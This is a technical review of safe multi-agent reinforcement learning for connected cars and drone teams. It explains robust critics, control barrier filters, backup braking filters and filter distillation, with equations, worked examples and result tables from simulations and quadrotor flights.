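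The program finds this set by calculating bounds on the policy's output over all permitted readings. The bounds are somewhat loose, so the estimate tends to be too pessimistic. The method doesn't need to train an attacker, and it can train the critic on stored experience alone. On three of four simulated robots, Liang and colleagues' method needed about half as many training steps as methods that train an attacker alongside the agent.

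The worst-case critic accounts for the consequences of a change in action, whereas ERNIE's penalty does not distinguish harmless changes from dangerous ones. Liang and colleagues give the example of two routes home, one of which passes close to a bomb. The policies for the two routes may be equally smooth, but a small steering error is fatal only on the route near the bomb.

In Safe-RMM, the policy loss for car $i$ is

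$$\mathcal{L}_i(\theta_i) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_t \min\big(\rho_t,\, \text{clip}(\rho_t)\big)\big(\hat{A}_i^t + \kappa\, \underline{Q}_i^t\big) + \mathcal{L}_i^{\text{reg}}(\theta_i).$$

Here $\rho_t$ is the new probability of the chosen action divided by the old one, and clipping limits the size of an update, as in ordinary PPO. $\hat{A}_i^t$ is the usual advantage, and $\kappa$ sets the weight of the worst case. The last term penalizes sensitivity to reading errors, most strongly in states where the choice of action matters most. (The published formula lacks the minus sign, but minimizing the loss requires it.)

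Suppose a car can go ahead of a crossing car or wait. Going has an advantage of 2 but a worst-case value of −20, because a misjudged gap could cause a crash. Waiting has an advantage of −1 and a worst-case value of 5. With $\kappa = 0.2$, the totals are −2 for going and 0 for waiting, so training now favours waiting.

### Barrier constraints that allow for sensor errors

Around each car, the lower-level controller draws an ellipse that grows with the car's speed $v_i$ and that other vehicles must stay out of:

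$$b(\mathbf{x}_i,\mathbf{x}_j) = \frac{(x_i-x_j)^2}{(a_i v_i)^2} + \frac{(y_i-y_j)^2}{(b_i v_i)^2} - 1 \ge 0,$$

where the constants $a_i$ and $b_i$ set its length and width. The ordinary barrier condition limits how fast $b$ may fall. The robust version requires this for every true state that is compatible with the reading $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$:

$$\min_{\|\mathbf{w}\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \Big[ L_f b(\hat{\mathbf{x}}-\mathbf{w}) + L_g b(\hat{\mathbf{x}}-\mathbf{w})\,\mathbf{u} + \alpha\big(b(\hat{\mathbf{x}}-\mathbf{w})\big) \Big] \ge 0.$$

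The first two terms together are the rate of change of $b$ under the control input $\mathbf{u}$, and $\mathbf{w}$ is the reading error.

In the earlier two-car example, the sensor read 10 m when the true gap was 6 m. A robust filter with $\epsilon = 4$ m assumes the smallest possible gap and permits a closing speed of 3 m/s instead of 5 m/s. It also permits only 3 m/s when the reading of 10 m is correct, so it restricts speed unnecessarily whenever the sensor is working. If the error exceeds 4 m, the guarantee no longer applies.

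### What the CARLA tests separate

Zhang and colleagues tested Safe-RMM in CARLA, a driving simulator. At an intersection, three connected cars met two simulated human drivers who ran a red light. On a highway, three connected cars came up behind three human-driven ones, one of which suddenly braked. They ran each method for 50 episodes with accurate data on the other vehicles' positions and speeds, and for 50 with each of three types of error in that data. The table shows the total collisions and the average efficiency score, which rewards speed and progress.

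| Method | Intersection: collisions in 200 episodes | Intersection: efficiency | Highway: collisions in 200 episodes | Highway: efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-RMM | 0 | 162 | 0 | 165 |
| Same, without the worst-case critic | 0 | 156 | 0 | 165 |
| Learned policy, simple controller, barrier shield | 7 | 65 | 5 | 58 |
| Learned policy, simple controller, no shield | 140 | 146 | 145 | 74 |
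| Rule-based planner, robust predictive controller | 8 | 113 | – | – |

The system had no collisions with or without the worst-case critic, so these tests showed no safety benefit from the critic. It made no difference to efficiency on the highway, but at the intersection it improved efficiency by 3.9% with sensor errors and 3.2% without them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the critic helps even when the sensors are accurate because human drivers start at random positions and speeds, which makes it difficult to choose between going and waiting.

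The lower level appears to matter far more, but the tests don't show which part of it is responsible. The shielded baseline also has a barrier but had 12 collisions. It differs from Safe-RMM in both its controller and its barrier, and no test ran Safe-RMM with an ordinary barrier instead of the robust one. The rule-based planner also had a robust controller and collided eight times, so the policy above the controller affects safety too. Zero collisions in 400 episodes would be consistent with a true collision rate of up to one in 134 episodes at 95% confidence.

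A barrier used only in training gives much weaker protection. In *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Attacks for Cooperative Self-Driving Vehicles*, Wang, Wang and Aouf (2025) trained three cars with a learned barrier as a soft constraint. Violations lowered the training objective, but no filter checked the cars' actions after training. Even without an attack, the three cars reached their goals in only 76% to 80% of episodes at a CARLA intersection with seven other vehicles. When an attacker altered all three camera images, success fell to between 42% and 58%. ERNIE did worse under the same attack, at 18% to 30%. Some of the failures may be cars that left the road rather than crashes.

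### When no permitted action is left

During training, Zhang and colleagues penalize the policy whenever the predictive controller finds no solution. The penalty makes such cases rarer but can't rule them out, and a barrier can't guarantee safety when no permitted action is left.

Suppose a car is approaching a stationary obstacle 10 m away at 5 m/s. With $\alpha$ at 0.5 per second, this is the highest speed the basic barrier condition permits at that distance. But if the car can brake at no more than 1 m/s², it needs $5^2/(2 \times 1) = 12.5$ m to stop, so it hits the obstacle at about 2.2 m/s even if it brakes immediately.

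The condition limits speed as if the car could choose its speed freely. To stay on the limit $v = \alpha h$ as the gap $h$ closes, the car would have to brake at $\alpha v$, here 2.5 m/s². If it cannot brake that hard, the filter's optimization problem is infeasible, meaning it has no solution. *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) describes this risk for systems with limited inputs in general.

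A smaller $\alpha$ avoids the problem. At 0.2 per second, a car driving at up to 5 m/s never has to brake harder than 1 m/s². But at 5 m/s it must stay at least 25 m from the obstacle, twice its stopping distance, so it would hardly move in dense traffic.

A safety filter needs recursive feasibility, the guarantee that if it has a permitted action now, it will have one at every later step. Backup control barrier functions provide this with a trusted backup controller and a backup set, a region in which that controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* (2025) explains that a state counts as safe if the backup controller can bring the system from there into the backup set without violating a safety constraint. *Backup Control Barrier Function Synthesis using Sum-of-Squares Reachability* (2026) points out that a very small backup set or an overcautious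 backup controller makes the whole filter overcautious.

### Checking the whole braking manoeuvre

Cars have an obvious backup, which is to brake to a standstill. Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026), in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, build their filter, the Backup-Horizon CBF (BH-CBF), on this manoeuvre. The backup controller brakes as hard as possible while steering along the centre of the car's route. The filter predicts this manoeuvre until every car has stopped, and records the smallest safety margin on the way:

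$$B(x_k) = \min_{1 \le t \le N} h\big(\bar{\xi}_{k+t}\big).$$

Here $\bar\xi_{k+t}$ is the predicted position and heading of the cars $t$ steps ahead, and $h$ is the margin to a lane boundary or another car. At 50 km/h, with braking of 6 m/s² and steps of 0.1 seconds, the prediction covers 26 steps. If $B$ is at least zero, the cars can still stop safely.

For a proposed action $u$, the filter predicts what happens if the car takes that action for one step and then brakes. It permits the action if

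$$h\big(\xi_{k+t}(u)\big) \ge (1-\lambda)\,B(x_k) \quad \text{for } t = 2, \dots, N.$$

The check begins at $t = 2$ because a command changes the car's speed first and its position one step later. The constant $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the margin one step may use up. If the policy's action fails the check, the filter looks for the closest action that passes.

Full braking always satisfies this filter's condition, so at least one action is always available. If the cars could brake safely at the previous step, they can still carry out the rest of that manoeuvre at the current one.

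In the example, $B$ is $10 - 12.5 = -2.5$ m, so the filter would have kept the car out of that position. Each step at 5 m/s reduces $B$ by 0.5 m. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the filter permits this as long as $B$ is at least 1 m, so the car can hold its speed until it is about 13.5 m from the obstacle. The one-step condition would still permit 6.75 m/s at that distance.

### Dividing the margin between two cars

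The margin between two cars depends on both cars' actions, but each car has to choose its action without knowing the other's. Letting each car use half of the permitted decrease in the margin, on the assumption that the other brakes, can fail over a finite time step. If both cars deviate from braking at once, their combined effect on the margin may be larger than the sum of their separate effects.

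Xu and colleagues solve this by measuring both departures along one fixed line. At every step, each car broadcasts its state and route, and its neighbours calculate the same braking predictions from them. For each predicted moment, they find the direction that separates the two rectangular cars and the distance $\bar d$ between them. The total departure that the two cars may use along this direction is

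$$\eta = \bar d - \varepsilon_{\text{veh}} - (1-\lambda)B,$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{veh}}$ is the required clearance, 10 cm in the tests. The car that is approaching the other gets the larger share:

$$\rho^{ij} = \frac{f^{ij} + \ell}{f^{ij} + f^{ji} + 2\ell}.$$

Here $f^{ij}$ is how far car $j$ lies ahead of car $i$, or zero if it lies behind, and $\ell$ is the car length, 4.6 m. A car that follows another at 10 m gets a share of $14.6/19.2$, or 76%. If the two braking predictions come within 3.1 m of each other and $\lambda = 0.5$, the budget is 1.5 m. The rear car may use 1.14 m and the front car 0.36 m, which leaves at least 1.6 m between them whatever each chooses within its share.

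The cars don't tell each other their proposed actions, so the filter also rejects some safe combinations, such as one car using more than its share while the other uses less. The advantage is that each car has to solve only a small problem of its own. In tests with up to 50 cars, the average calculation took no more than 8 of the 100 milliseconds available. A central filter for all the cars took more than 100 milliseconds with 20 or more cars.

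### As a reward in pre-training

The two main authors of BH-CBF had already used a one-step barrier as a reward. Xu and Alrifaee (2026), in *Beyond Safety Filtering*, calculate a value $\psi$ that is negative when an action violates the barrier condition, and turn it into a penalty:

$$\rho(\psi) = -\min\Big\{\max\Big\{-\frac{\psi}{\psi_{\text{th}}},\, 0\Big\},\, 1\Big\}.$$

With a threshold $\psi_{\text{th}}$ of 0.1, the penalty is 0.4 for a violation of −0.04 and 1 for any violation beyond −0.1. At a simulated intersection, this reward scored 7.2 on average across all tested settings, while a reward based on time to collision (the time until two cars would hit at constant speed) averaged −2.3. With the best setting for each, the scores were closer, at 8.5 and 7.7, so the main benefit was easier tuning.

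With BH-CBF, the reward can penalize an action earlier, as soon as it uses up too much of the braking margin and well before a collision is imminent. Xu and colleagues trained ten policies with each type of reward, half on a model of a roundabout in Aachen and half on a nearby intersection. They then tested every policy on both maps without a filter.

| Safety reward | Collisions per km, training map | Collisions per km, other map |
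|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | 0.86 | 1.27 |
| One-step barrier | 0.71 | 1.61 |
| Braking margin (BH-CBF) | 0.05 | 0.59 |

The long view makes a large difference on the training map, where throughput was about the same for all three. But 0.59 collisions per kilometre on the other map is far too many for any road. A policy trained with a reward learns to behave safely in situations like those it trained on, and the new map evidently contained different ones.

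### As a filter in operation

For the next test, Xu and colleagues deliberately chose ten bad policies from early in training. They ran each with eleven filters, all tuned for safety and throughput, in 60 one-minute runs per filter. A run loses the guarantee if the cars reach a state from which braking would violate a margin. The last two columns show how many times per 1,000 steps a car had to switch to full braking and how many cars reached their goals per second.

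| Filter | Collisions per km | Runs that lost the guarantee | Full braking | Throughput |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | 60 | – | 0.87 |
| BH-CBF with a one-step condition | 0.61 | 60 | – | 0.91 |
| Best other one-step filter | 0.25 | 60 | – | 1.12 |
| Backup CBF with a fixed horizon | 0 | 14 | 3.3 | 1.19 |
| Model predictive shielding | 0 | 0 | 65.7 | 1.18 |
| BH-CBF | 0 | 0 | 3.3 | 1.20 |

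The version in the second row uses the same exact vehicle shapes as BH-CBF and differs only in looking just one step ahead, yet it still collided. Every collision under a one-step filter followed a step in which the filter's problem had no solution. When Xu and colleagues kept the braking prediction but replaced the exact shapes with rounder approximations, no collisions occurred. Recursive feasibility therefore mattered more here than precise geometry.

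Model predictive shielding, which accepts an action or replaces it with the backup, kept the guarantee in every run with almost the same throughput. However, each car switched to full braking every 1.5 seconds on average, compared with every 30 seconds for BH-CBF. Such frequent braking is uncomfortable for passengers and may also affect how any human driver behind reacts.

Splitting the permitted decrease in half broke the guarantee in 4 of 60 runs, although no collision followed. The problem with the simple split therefore occurs in traffic as well as in theory.

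### As a filter during fine-tuning

A policy that collides on a new map could improve by training there, but in ordinary training it would learn by colliding. Xu and colleagues therefore leave the filter on while the policy learns. The simulator executes the filtered action, and the policy loses reward in proportion to how much the filter changed its speed and steering. Without this penalty, training would do little to discourage the policy from proposing unsafe actions, since the filter would always correct them.

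With the filter, the ten bad policies had no collisions during 20 fine-tuning runs, ten on map types they knew and ten on one they didn't. Fine-tuning without a filter caused 2.29 collisions per kilometre with the time-to-collision reward and 0.96 with the BH-CBF reward. After fine-tuning with the filter, it changed 6.1% of the policies' actions, down from 13.7%, and each car needed full braking about once every seven minutes. The policies also became much safer when run without the filter, with 0.04 collisions per kilometre. Fine-tuning with model predictive shielding reached the same figure, so the improvement seems to come from penalizing interventions rather than from a particular filter.

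### Recorded traffic at a roundabout

The last test replaced real drivers with the fine-tuned policies and their filter. Xu and colleagues used drone recordings of traffic at the Aachen roundabout, keeping only the periods with just cars and vans, which contained 1,264 vehicles and 115 km of driving. Each simulated vehicle matched a recorded one in size, entry time, entry speed and route.

The median travel time fell by 14%, from 12.0 to 10.3 seconds, and no vehicles collided. Before entering, 2.0% of the connected vehicles stopped, compared with 13.8% of human-driven vehicles. About 90% of the time saved came before the vehicles merged into the ring. The ride was rougher, with jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) about four times as high.

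Much of the gain comes from driving in ways that people can't or shouldn't. The policies entered about half the time when a circulating car was 1.39 seconds away, while human drivers wanted 3.89 seconds. The policies could accept the shorter gap because they received the other cars' routes and because the filter has no rule about right of way. In one recorded scene, the circulating car had to slow from 8.8 to about 3 m/s to let the other in. That may be efficient when all the cars cooperate, but a human driver in the ring would be alarmed and might not brake in time.

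Driving 115 km without a collision is very little evidence of safety. If collisions were random events, that result would still be consistent with a collision every 38 km. The proof is stronger evidence, but its assumptions may not hold on a real road.

### An exact model of how cars move

The proof assumes that each car moves exactly as the filter's equations predict, and it covers only the moments when the filter runs, 0.1 seconds apart. The simulator uses the same equations, so these tests could not have revealed an error in them.

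Braking is the most obvious weak point. The filter predicts that a car travelling at 50 km/h and braking at 6 m/s² will stop in 16.1 m. If a wet road limits braking to 4 m/s², the car needs 24.1 m. The extra 8 m far exceeds the required clearance of 10 cm, so the filter would approve actions that leave the car unable to stop in time, and its backup would fail for the same reason.

Robust training can help with this indirectly. A policy trained with varying road grip may learn to keep longer gaps, and the filter passes cautious actions on unchanged, so the cars would come close to its limits less often. But the policy can't correct the filter's prediction, and in an emergency the filter determines the action. The filter itself needs pessimistic values, which depend on the situation. When one car follows another, the cautious assumption is that the following car brakes weakly and the car ahead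 brakes hard.

### Cooperative vehicles

The shares protect two cars only if both keep to them. A human driver has no share, and pedestrians and cyclists don't broadcast their routes. Xu and colleagues list mixed traffic and these other road users as future work. The proof also assumes that no vehicle appears where a collision is already unavoidable, but a car pulling out of a hidden driveway could do this.

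Robust training can help more here than with braking. By training among many simulated drivers, a policy can learn that some run red lights and slow down where one might appear. Safe-RMM trained among simulated human drivers, and its worst-case critic brought a small gain at the intersection, where those drivers were most dangerous. Such training makes bad encounters rarer, but the uncooperative vehicle still isn't bound by its half of the agreement. To guarantee safety, the filter would have to leave the whole margin to that vehicle and assume the worst it could physically do, which might bring a car to a halt at every busy roundabout.

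### Reliable communication without delay

BH-CBF needs a fresh message from every neighbour at every step. Under a common standard, vehicles broadcast safety messages ten times a second, according to *Decentralized Merging Control of Connected and Automated Vehicles to Enhance Safety* (2025), so a single lost message leaves the filter one full step out of date. Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h is about to brake hard when its messages stop. After 0.3 seconds, its neighbours can't tell whether it has braked or kept its speed, and its stopping point differs by 4.2 m between the two cases.

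Beger, Chen and Hirche (2026), in *Where to Put Safety?*, calculated how delay weakens a barrier for a single machine with a remote controller. Let $\Delta$ be the largest disturbance per step that a local filter with fresh measurements can tolerate. For the remote controller's next step, the limit is

$$\bar w = \frac{\Delta}{S_{\tau+1} + (1-\gamma)\,S_\tau} - d_u, \qquad S_r = \sum_{j=0}^{r-1} L^j.$$

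Here $\tau$ is the known delay in steps, $L$ is the largest factor by which an error can grow in one step, and $\gamma$ is the share of the margin that one step may use up. The term $d_u$ accounts for delay that the controller can't predict. If errors don't grow ($L = 1$) and $\gamma = 0.5$, one step of known delay reduces the tolerable disturbance to 40% of $\Delta$, and two steps reduce it to 25%. A car has fresh measurements of its own motion, but its information about its neighbours is delayed, like the remote controller's.

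When messages also go missing at random, the safety guarantee becomes probabilistic. *Safety Controller Synthesis for Stochastic Networked Systems under Communication Constraints* (2025) gives a lower bound on the probability of staying safe, which depends on the delay and the loss rate. Work on delay and loss together is recent, and *Safe Packetized Control for Stochastic Constrained Networked Systems* (2026) describes their combined effect as unexplored for the class of systems it studies.

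A worst-case critic doesn't cover missing messages well, because it prepares a policy for readings that are wrong by a limited amount, and a missing message puts no such limit on the error. Training with randomly dropped messages would be more relevant, since a policy could learn to slow down when a neighbour's messages stop. The filter would still calculate with the old data, so it needs its own rule for missing messages, such as adding the 4.2 m to the required clearance after 0.3 seconds and braking to a stop if the messages don't return.

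## Drone teams: what happens when the safety filter is removed

The braking filter for connected cars needs a fresh message from every neighbour at every step. A drone team that needed its safety filter only during training would avoid this dependence. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) train a policy to reproduce the filter's corrections, a method called filter distillation, and then fly the drones without the filter.

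### The cost of a central filter

Each simulated drone is a disc with a 15 cm radius that must cross a 10 by 10 m arena with round obstacles. In one version of the simulator, a drone's command sets its velocity directly. In the other, the command sets its acceleration, so the drone has momentum, as real drones do.

During training, a central filter takes the actions $\mathbf{u}^{\text{raw}}$ that all the drones propose and finds the closest joint action that satisfies every safety constraint:

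$$\min_{\mathbf{u}} \; \|\mathbf{u} - \mathbf{u}^{\text{raw}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h_c \ge -\alpha h_c \;\text{ for every constraint } c.$$

This is the basic barrier condition, with $\alpha$ set to 3 per second for velocity commands. Each pair of drones needs its own constraint, so $n$ drones need $n(n-1)/2$ of them, which is 3 for three drones and 190 for twenty. Each drone also needs one constraint per obstacle and four for the walls. With two obstacles, the total is 21 constraints for three drones and 310 for twenty.

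The calculation takes 0.3 milliseconds for three drones and 16.9 milliseconds for twenty, which is about a third of the 50 milliseconds between commands. If the time kept growing at the same rate, it would fill the whole interval at about 33 drones. Zhang, So and colleagues (2024) found a similar limit in *GCBF+*, where they could not test central barrier filters with more than 32 agents.

The learned policy takes 0.6 milliseconds per drone, whatever the size of the team. Running twenty policies one after another on a single computer would still take 12 milliseconds, so total computation falls only modestly. More importantly, the filter needs the state and proposed action of every drone before it can start, while each policy needs only what its own drone senses.

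### Why a policy trained behind a filter is unsafe without it

Suppose a drone is 20 cm outside the margin around an obstacle, where the filter limits its approach speed to 0.6 m/s. Whether the policy proposes 0.8, 1.4 or 2 m/s, the drone flies at 0.6 m/s and earns the same reward. A critic that scores the proposed speed therefore gives 2 m/s the same value as 0.6 m/s, although without the filter the faster approach may end in a crash.

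Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. They prove that an accurate critic assigns the same value to all the unsafe proposals that the filter maps to the same safe action. Many algorithms improve a policy by following the critic's slope, but the slope is zero across these proposals, so it can't guide the policy back from 2 m/s to 0.6 m/s.

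A common remedy is to subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the square of the filter's correction. The penalty for proposing 2 m/s is then 49 times the penalty for proposing 0.8 m/s, which restores the slope in the reward. Xu and colleagues used a penalty on corrections to fine-tune their cars' policies. *CBF-RL* (2025) combines filtered training with a barrier term in the reward, and its humanoid robot then avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without a filter.

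The filter also keeps dangerous situations out of the training data. Gadipudi and colleagues recorded no collisions in any training run of their method, so the policy never trained on situations where two drones were a few centimetres apart and closing fast. Without the filter, a small error can put a drone in that situation.

Together, the two problems can be severe. In tests with three drones, four obstacles and acceleration commands, soft actor–critic trained behind the filter collided in 98.3% of episodes after the filter was removed. Action aliasing does not cause such harm while the filter stays on. According to *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), a policy trained behind a filter can eventually perform as well as one trained to account for the constraints, provided that the same filter is used in deployment.

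### Copying the filter at artificial near-collisions

The method by Gadipudi and colleagues has five steps.

1. The drones train in simulation with the central filter on. The program stores each proposed action, the action that the drone executed, the reward and the next observations.
2. Critics learn the value of executed actions only, using an existing algorithm called implicit Q-learning (IQL).
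3. The policy learns to copy the executed actions, with more weight on those that turned out better than expected.
4. The program creates artificial near-collisions, calculates the filter's correction for each, and trains the policy to copy it.
5. The developers remove the filter, and each drone acts on its own observations.

In step 2, the target for an executed action is $r + \gamma V(o')$, where $V(o')$ estimates the value of the next observations. When training $V$, IQL weights the squared error by 0.7 if an executed action did better than $V$ predicted and by 0.3 otherwise. This pulls $V$ towards the values of the better executed actions, and training never evaluates the critic on an action that no drone has flown. In step 3, an action's weight grows exponentially with its advantage, so an action whose advantage is 0.4 higher counts about 3.3 times as much.

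Step 4 is the distillation. At each update, the program draws 256 states. In 40% of them, it places drones within 60 cm of an obstacle, a wall or one another and heads them towards it. Another 30% come from the stored flights, and the rest are stored states with random shifts. In each state $x$, a simple controller proposes flying towards the goal with some sideways steering around obstacles, and the filter corrects the proposal to $y(x)$. The policy $\pi$ then minimizes

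$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left\| \frac{\pi(o_i) - y_i(x)}{u_{\max}} \right\|^2\right],$$

where $u_{\max}$ is the largest permitted command. No drone flies these states, even in simulation, so the policy can learn from near-collisions without causing any.

The filter uses the positions of all the drones, but the local-observation policy observes only what is within 2.5 or 3 m. An attention network combines information about any number of neighbours into a fixed-length list, so the same policy can run in a larger team.

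### From imitation error to lost distance

For velocity commands, Gadipudi and colleagues prove how much distance an imperfect copy of the filter can lose. Let $e$ be the difference between the team's joint action and the filter's, in m/s, and let $\nu$ be how much faster a margin shrinks than the filter would allow. Then $\nu$ is at most $e$ for an obstacle and at most $\sqrt{2}\,e$ for a pair of drones. If the margin $h$ starts at zero or above and $\nu$ never exceeds $\bar\nu$,

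$$h_{t+1} \ge (1-\alpha\,\Delta t)\,h_t - \Delta t\,\nu_t, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad h_t \ge -\frac{\bar\nu}{\alpha} \;\text{ at every step.}$$

The filter keeps an extra 7.5 cm around obstacles and 20 cm between drones, so a collision requires $h$ to fall below −7.5 or −20 cm, respectively. If the joint action is never more than 0.15 m/s from the filter's and $\alpha = 3$, a drone can intrude at most 0.15/3 m, or 5 cm, into the obstacle margin, which leaves 2.5 cm. Two drones can intrude at most 7.1 cm into the 20 cm margin between them. At an error of 0.3 m/s, a drone can intrude up to 10 cm into the obstacle margin, so the bound no longer rules out a crash.

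Errors don't keep building up over a long flight. In the example, each step adds at most 0.75 cm to the intrusion but also removes 15% of what is already there, and the two balance at 5 cm.

A drone with local observations can't copy the filter exactly, because the right correction depends on what its neighbour was about to do. An exact copy isn't necessary, though, because two drones cannot collide if each stays within 0.3 m/s of its half of the shared limit. Splitting the limit evenly sometimes failed for cars, but it works for round drones with velocity commands because a straight-line estimate never overstates the distance between them.

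The proof is much weaker for acceleration commands, which are closer to real flight. With these commands, the time between commands adds an error that can use up most of the 10 cm obstacle margin. In a simulated worst case, a drone passing an obstacle sideways lost 8 to 10 cm of that margin. Gadipudi and colleagues therefore measure the safety of these policies instead of claiming a guarantee.

### Coverage and the chance of a collision

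A small average imitation error is useful only if the drones meet situations like those in the distillation set. The coverage assumption is that no kind of situation is more than $C$ times as common in flight as in the set, for some constant $C$. If two drones pass within 30 cm in 2% of the set's artificial states but in 6% of real flight, $C$ is at least 3. If a kind of situation arises in flight that the set doesn't contain, no finite $C$ exists and the guarantee doesn't apply.

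Under this assumption, the probability of having hit obstacle $c$ at any given step is at most

$$\frac{C\;\mathbb{E}[\nu^2]}{(\alpha\rho)^2},$$

where $\rho$ is the extra distance of 7.5 cm and the average runs over the distillation set. In a team of five with velocity commands, the root-mean-square value of $\nu$ was about 0.05 m/s. The measured $C$ for obstacles was at most 0.83, because the set contains so many near-collisions. The bound is then about 4% per step. Adding up the steps takes it above 100% after 25 of them, or 1.25 seconds, while an episode can last 50 seconds. If the formula uses the distillation loss instead of the measured $\nu$, as a developer would before any test, the bound exceeds 100% at a single step.

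The paper's claim that the training loss "certifies" safety is therefore too strong for these policies, but the loss is still a useful warning sign. Across 21 velocity-command policies, its rank correlation with the collision rate was 0.86, and each of the 724 collisions in those tests followed a run of excessive $\nu$, as the theorem requires.

### Collisions without the filter

In the main tests, the drones start on a circle and fly to the opposite side, so they all meet near the obstacles in the middle. Each cell shows the percentage of episodes with a collision, followed by the percentage of drones that reached their goals, from three training runs with 100 episodes each. Gadipudi and colleagues adapted the CBF-RL reward to teams.

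| Drones and obstacles | Command | Distilled, local observation | Distilled, full observation | CBF-RL, local observation | CBF-RL, full observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 drone, 4 obstacles | Velocity | 0.0 / 100 | 0.3 / 99.3 | 0.0 / 99.3 | 0.3 / 99.3 |
| 1 drone, 4 obstacles | Acceleration | 0.0 / 100 | 0.0 / 100 | 2.7 / 99.0 | 4.0 / 97.3 |
| 3 drones, 2 obstacles | Velocity | 0.0 / 100 | 0.0 / 100 | 5.7 / 37.7 | 3.3 / 94.3 |
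| 3 drones, 2 obstacles | Acceleration | 0.0 / 100 | 0.3 / 100 | 22.7 / 99.3 | 23.7 / 100 |
| 3 drones, 4 obstacles | Velocity | 0.0 / 95.4 | 7.3 / 99.7 | 4.7 / 0.0 | 20.7 / 0.2 |
| 3 drones, 4 obstacles | Acceleration | 0.0 / 93.4 | 8.3 / 98.9 | 44.0 / 11.4 | 67.3 / 12.4 |

The distilled policies with local observation had no collisions in 1,800 episodes. The abstract describes all of these as multi-agent, but 600 had a single drone. With no collisions in the other 1,200, the true collision rate for teams could still be as high as one in 400 episodes, at 95% confidence. In another setting, with five drones, four obstacles and velocity commands, a local-observation policy collided in 0.7% of episodes.

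With three drones and four obstacles, the full-observation policies collided in 7.3% and 8.3% of episodes, and all of the collisions were with obstacles. These policies flew through narrow gaps where the local-observation policies waited. Because of the waiting, about 5% of the drones never reached their goals, but about the same share failed to reach them with the filter itself.

The full-observation policies used a simpler network without attention, which is a more likely cause of their worse safety than the extra information. In a separate comparison that changed only the sensing radius, a policy with unlimited range had no collisions in the same setting. Gadipudi and colleagues, however, conclude that local sensing is safer.

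CBF-RL did about as well as distillation with one drone but far worse with three. Its reward discourages approaching any obstacle or neighbour, but every route through a crowded crossing approaches one. With four obstacles, three drones trained with it reached at most 13% of their goals even with the filter on. This doesn't contradict the humanoid result, since that robot had no teammates to avoid.

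### From three drones to twenty

Policies trained with three drones and acceleration commands ran unchanged in larger teams. With up to eight drones, no episode ended in a collision, either on the circle or with random starts and goals. With random starts and goals, collisions occurred in fewer than 1% of episodes for teams of more than eight and up to sixteen drones, and in 3.3% for teams of twenty. On the circle, collisions occurred only with more than twelve drones, and most were with obstacles.

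Velocity commands transferred less well. A policy trained with five drones collided in 16.3% of episodes with sixteen drones. The team's total deviation from the filter rose from 0.49 m/s on the distillation set to 1.70 m/s in flight. The increase in team size alone would raise the total to only about 0.88 m/s, so each drone also copied the filter less accurately in the larger team. The coverage assumption presumes that this kind of failure does not occur.

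Gadipudi and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time to find out which ones matter. The cells again show collisions and goals reached, for local observation and acceleration commands.

| Training | 3 drones, 4 obstacles | 16 drones, 2 obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| IQL and distillation | 0.0 / 93.4 | 7.0 / 99.6 |
| Distillation only | 0.0 / 93.2 | 2.0 / 92.6 |
| IQL only | 8.0 / 99.9 | 100 / 99.9 |
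| Soft actor–critic and distillation | 0.0 / 95.4 | 13.0 / 99.6 |
| Soft actor–critic only | 98.3 / 100 | 100 / 99.7 |

Learning from executed actions cut the collision rate from 98.3% to 8.0% for three drones but did not reduce it for sixteen. Distillation cut the rate to zero for three drones with either learning algorithm, and on its own it was the safest option for sixteen. IQL mainly helps the drones reach their goals.

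Developers can shift this balance by changing the weight of the distillation loss. Doubling it from the default cut collisions among sixteen drones from 7.0% to 1.3% and left the share of goals reached at 99.6%. Reducing it to a fifth of the default raised collisions to 36.0%. With three drones, the number used in training, there were no collisions at any of these settings, so a test at that size would not have revealed the difference.

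### Flights with real quadrotors

Gadipudi and colleagues then flew the acceleration-command policies on Crazyflies, palm-sized quadrotors, without a filter.

| Observation | Drones | Flights | Flights with contact | Closest distance between centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 3 | 8 | 0 | 18 cm |
| Local | 3 | 8 | 1 | Contact |
| Local | 5 | 2 | 0 | 20 cm |

The propellers of two drones touch when the drones are 13 cm apart, so the closest pass without contact left a 5 cm gap between propellers. The only contact happened when two drones met at a central opening in a tight row of obstacles. The policy steered them into each other, and neither the motors nor the tracking was at fault. The same kind of policy had no collisions in 300 simulated episodes with three drones and four obstacles, but those episodes had randomly placed obstacles, so tight rows were probably rare.

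The flights were less demanding than real operation. The drones stayed at a fixed height and flew at no more than 0.375 m/s along each axis. A motion-capture system, which would not be available outdoors, supplied their positions, and a laptop computed what each drone would have sensed and calculated its commands. Three of the full-observation flights used virtual obstacles. The drones followed their commands to within 2.4 cm at least 95% of the time, so the tests covered only small tracking errors.

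### Learned barriers and filters that stay on

*Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions Guided Distributed Collision-avoidance Multi-agent Control* (2023), the forerunner of GCBF+, uses a trained neural network as the barrier function. The network takes in a drone's neighbours as a graph, so it can handle any number of them. In flight, the barrier function determines when a drone switches from a goal-seeking controller to a safe one. If the safe controller's action still violates the barrier condition, the drones exchange their planned actions and refine them.

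GCBF+ dropped both mechanisms. During training, a central filter based on the learned barrier corrects the actions of a simple goal-seeking controller, and the policy learns to copy the corrected actions. In flight, the drones use only the policy. GCBF+ is therefore also a form of filter distillation, but it learns the barrier too. To label training states, the program simulates the current policy for up to 32 steps and counts a state as safe only if no collision follows.

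GCBF+ was trained with 8 agents and ran with up to 1,024. In simulations with 128 obstacles, more than 98% of agents reached their goals without a collision. This is a percentage of agents, whereas Gadipudi and colleagues report a percentage of episodes. At 98%, about 20 of 1,024 agents fail in every run, and some of these failures may be collisions. As the arena filled up, more agents got stuck, because the goal-seeking controller can't resolve a deadlock.

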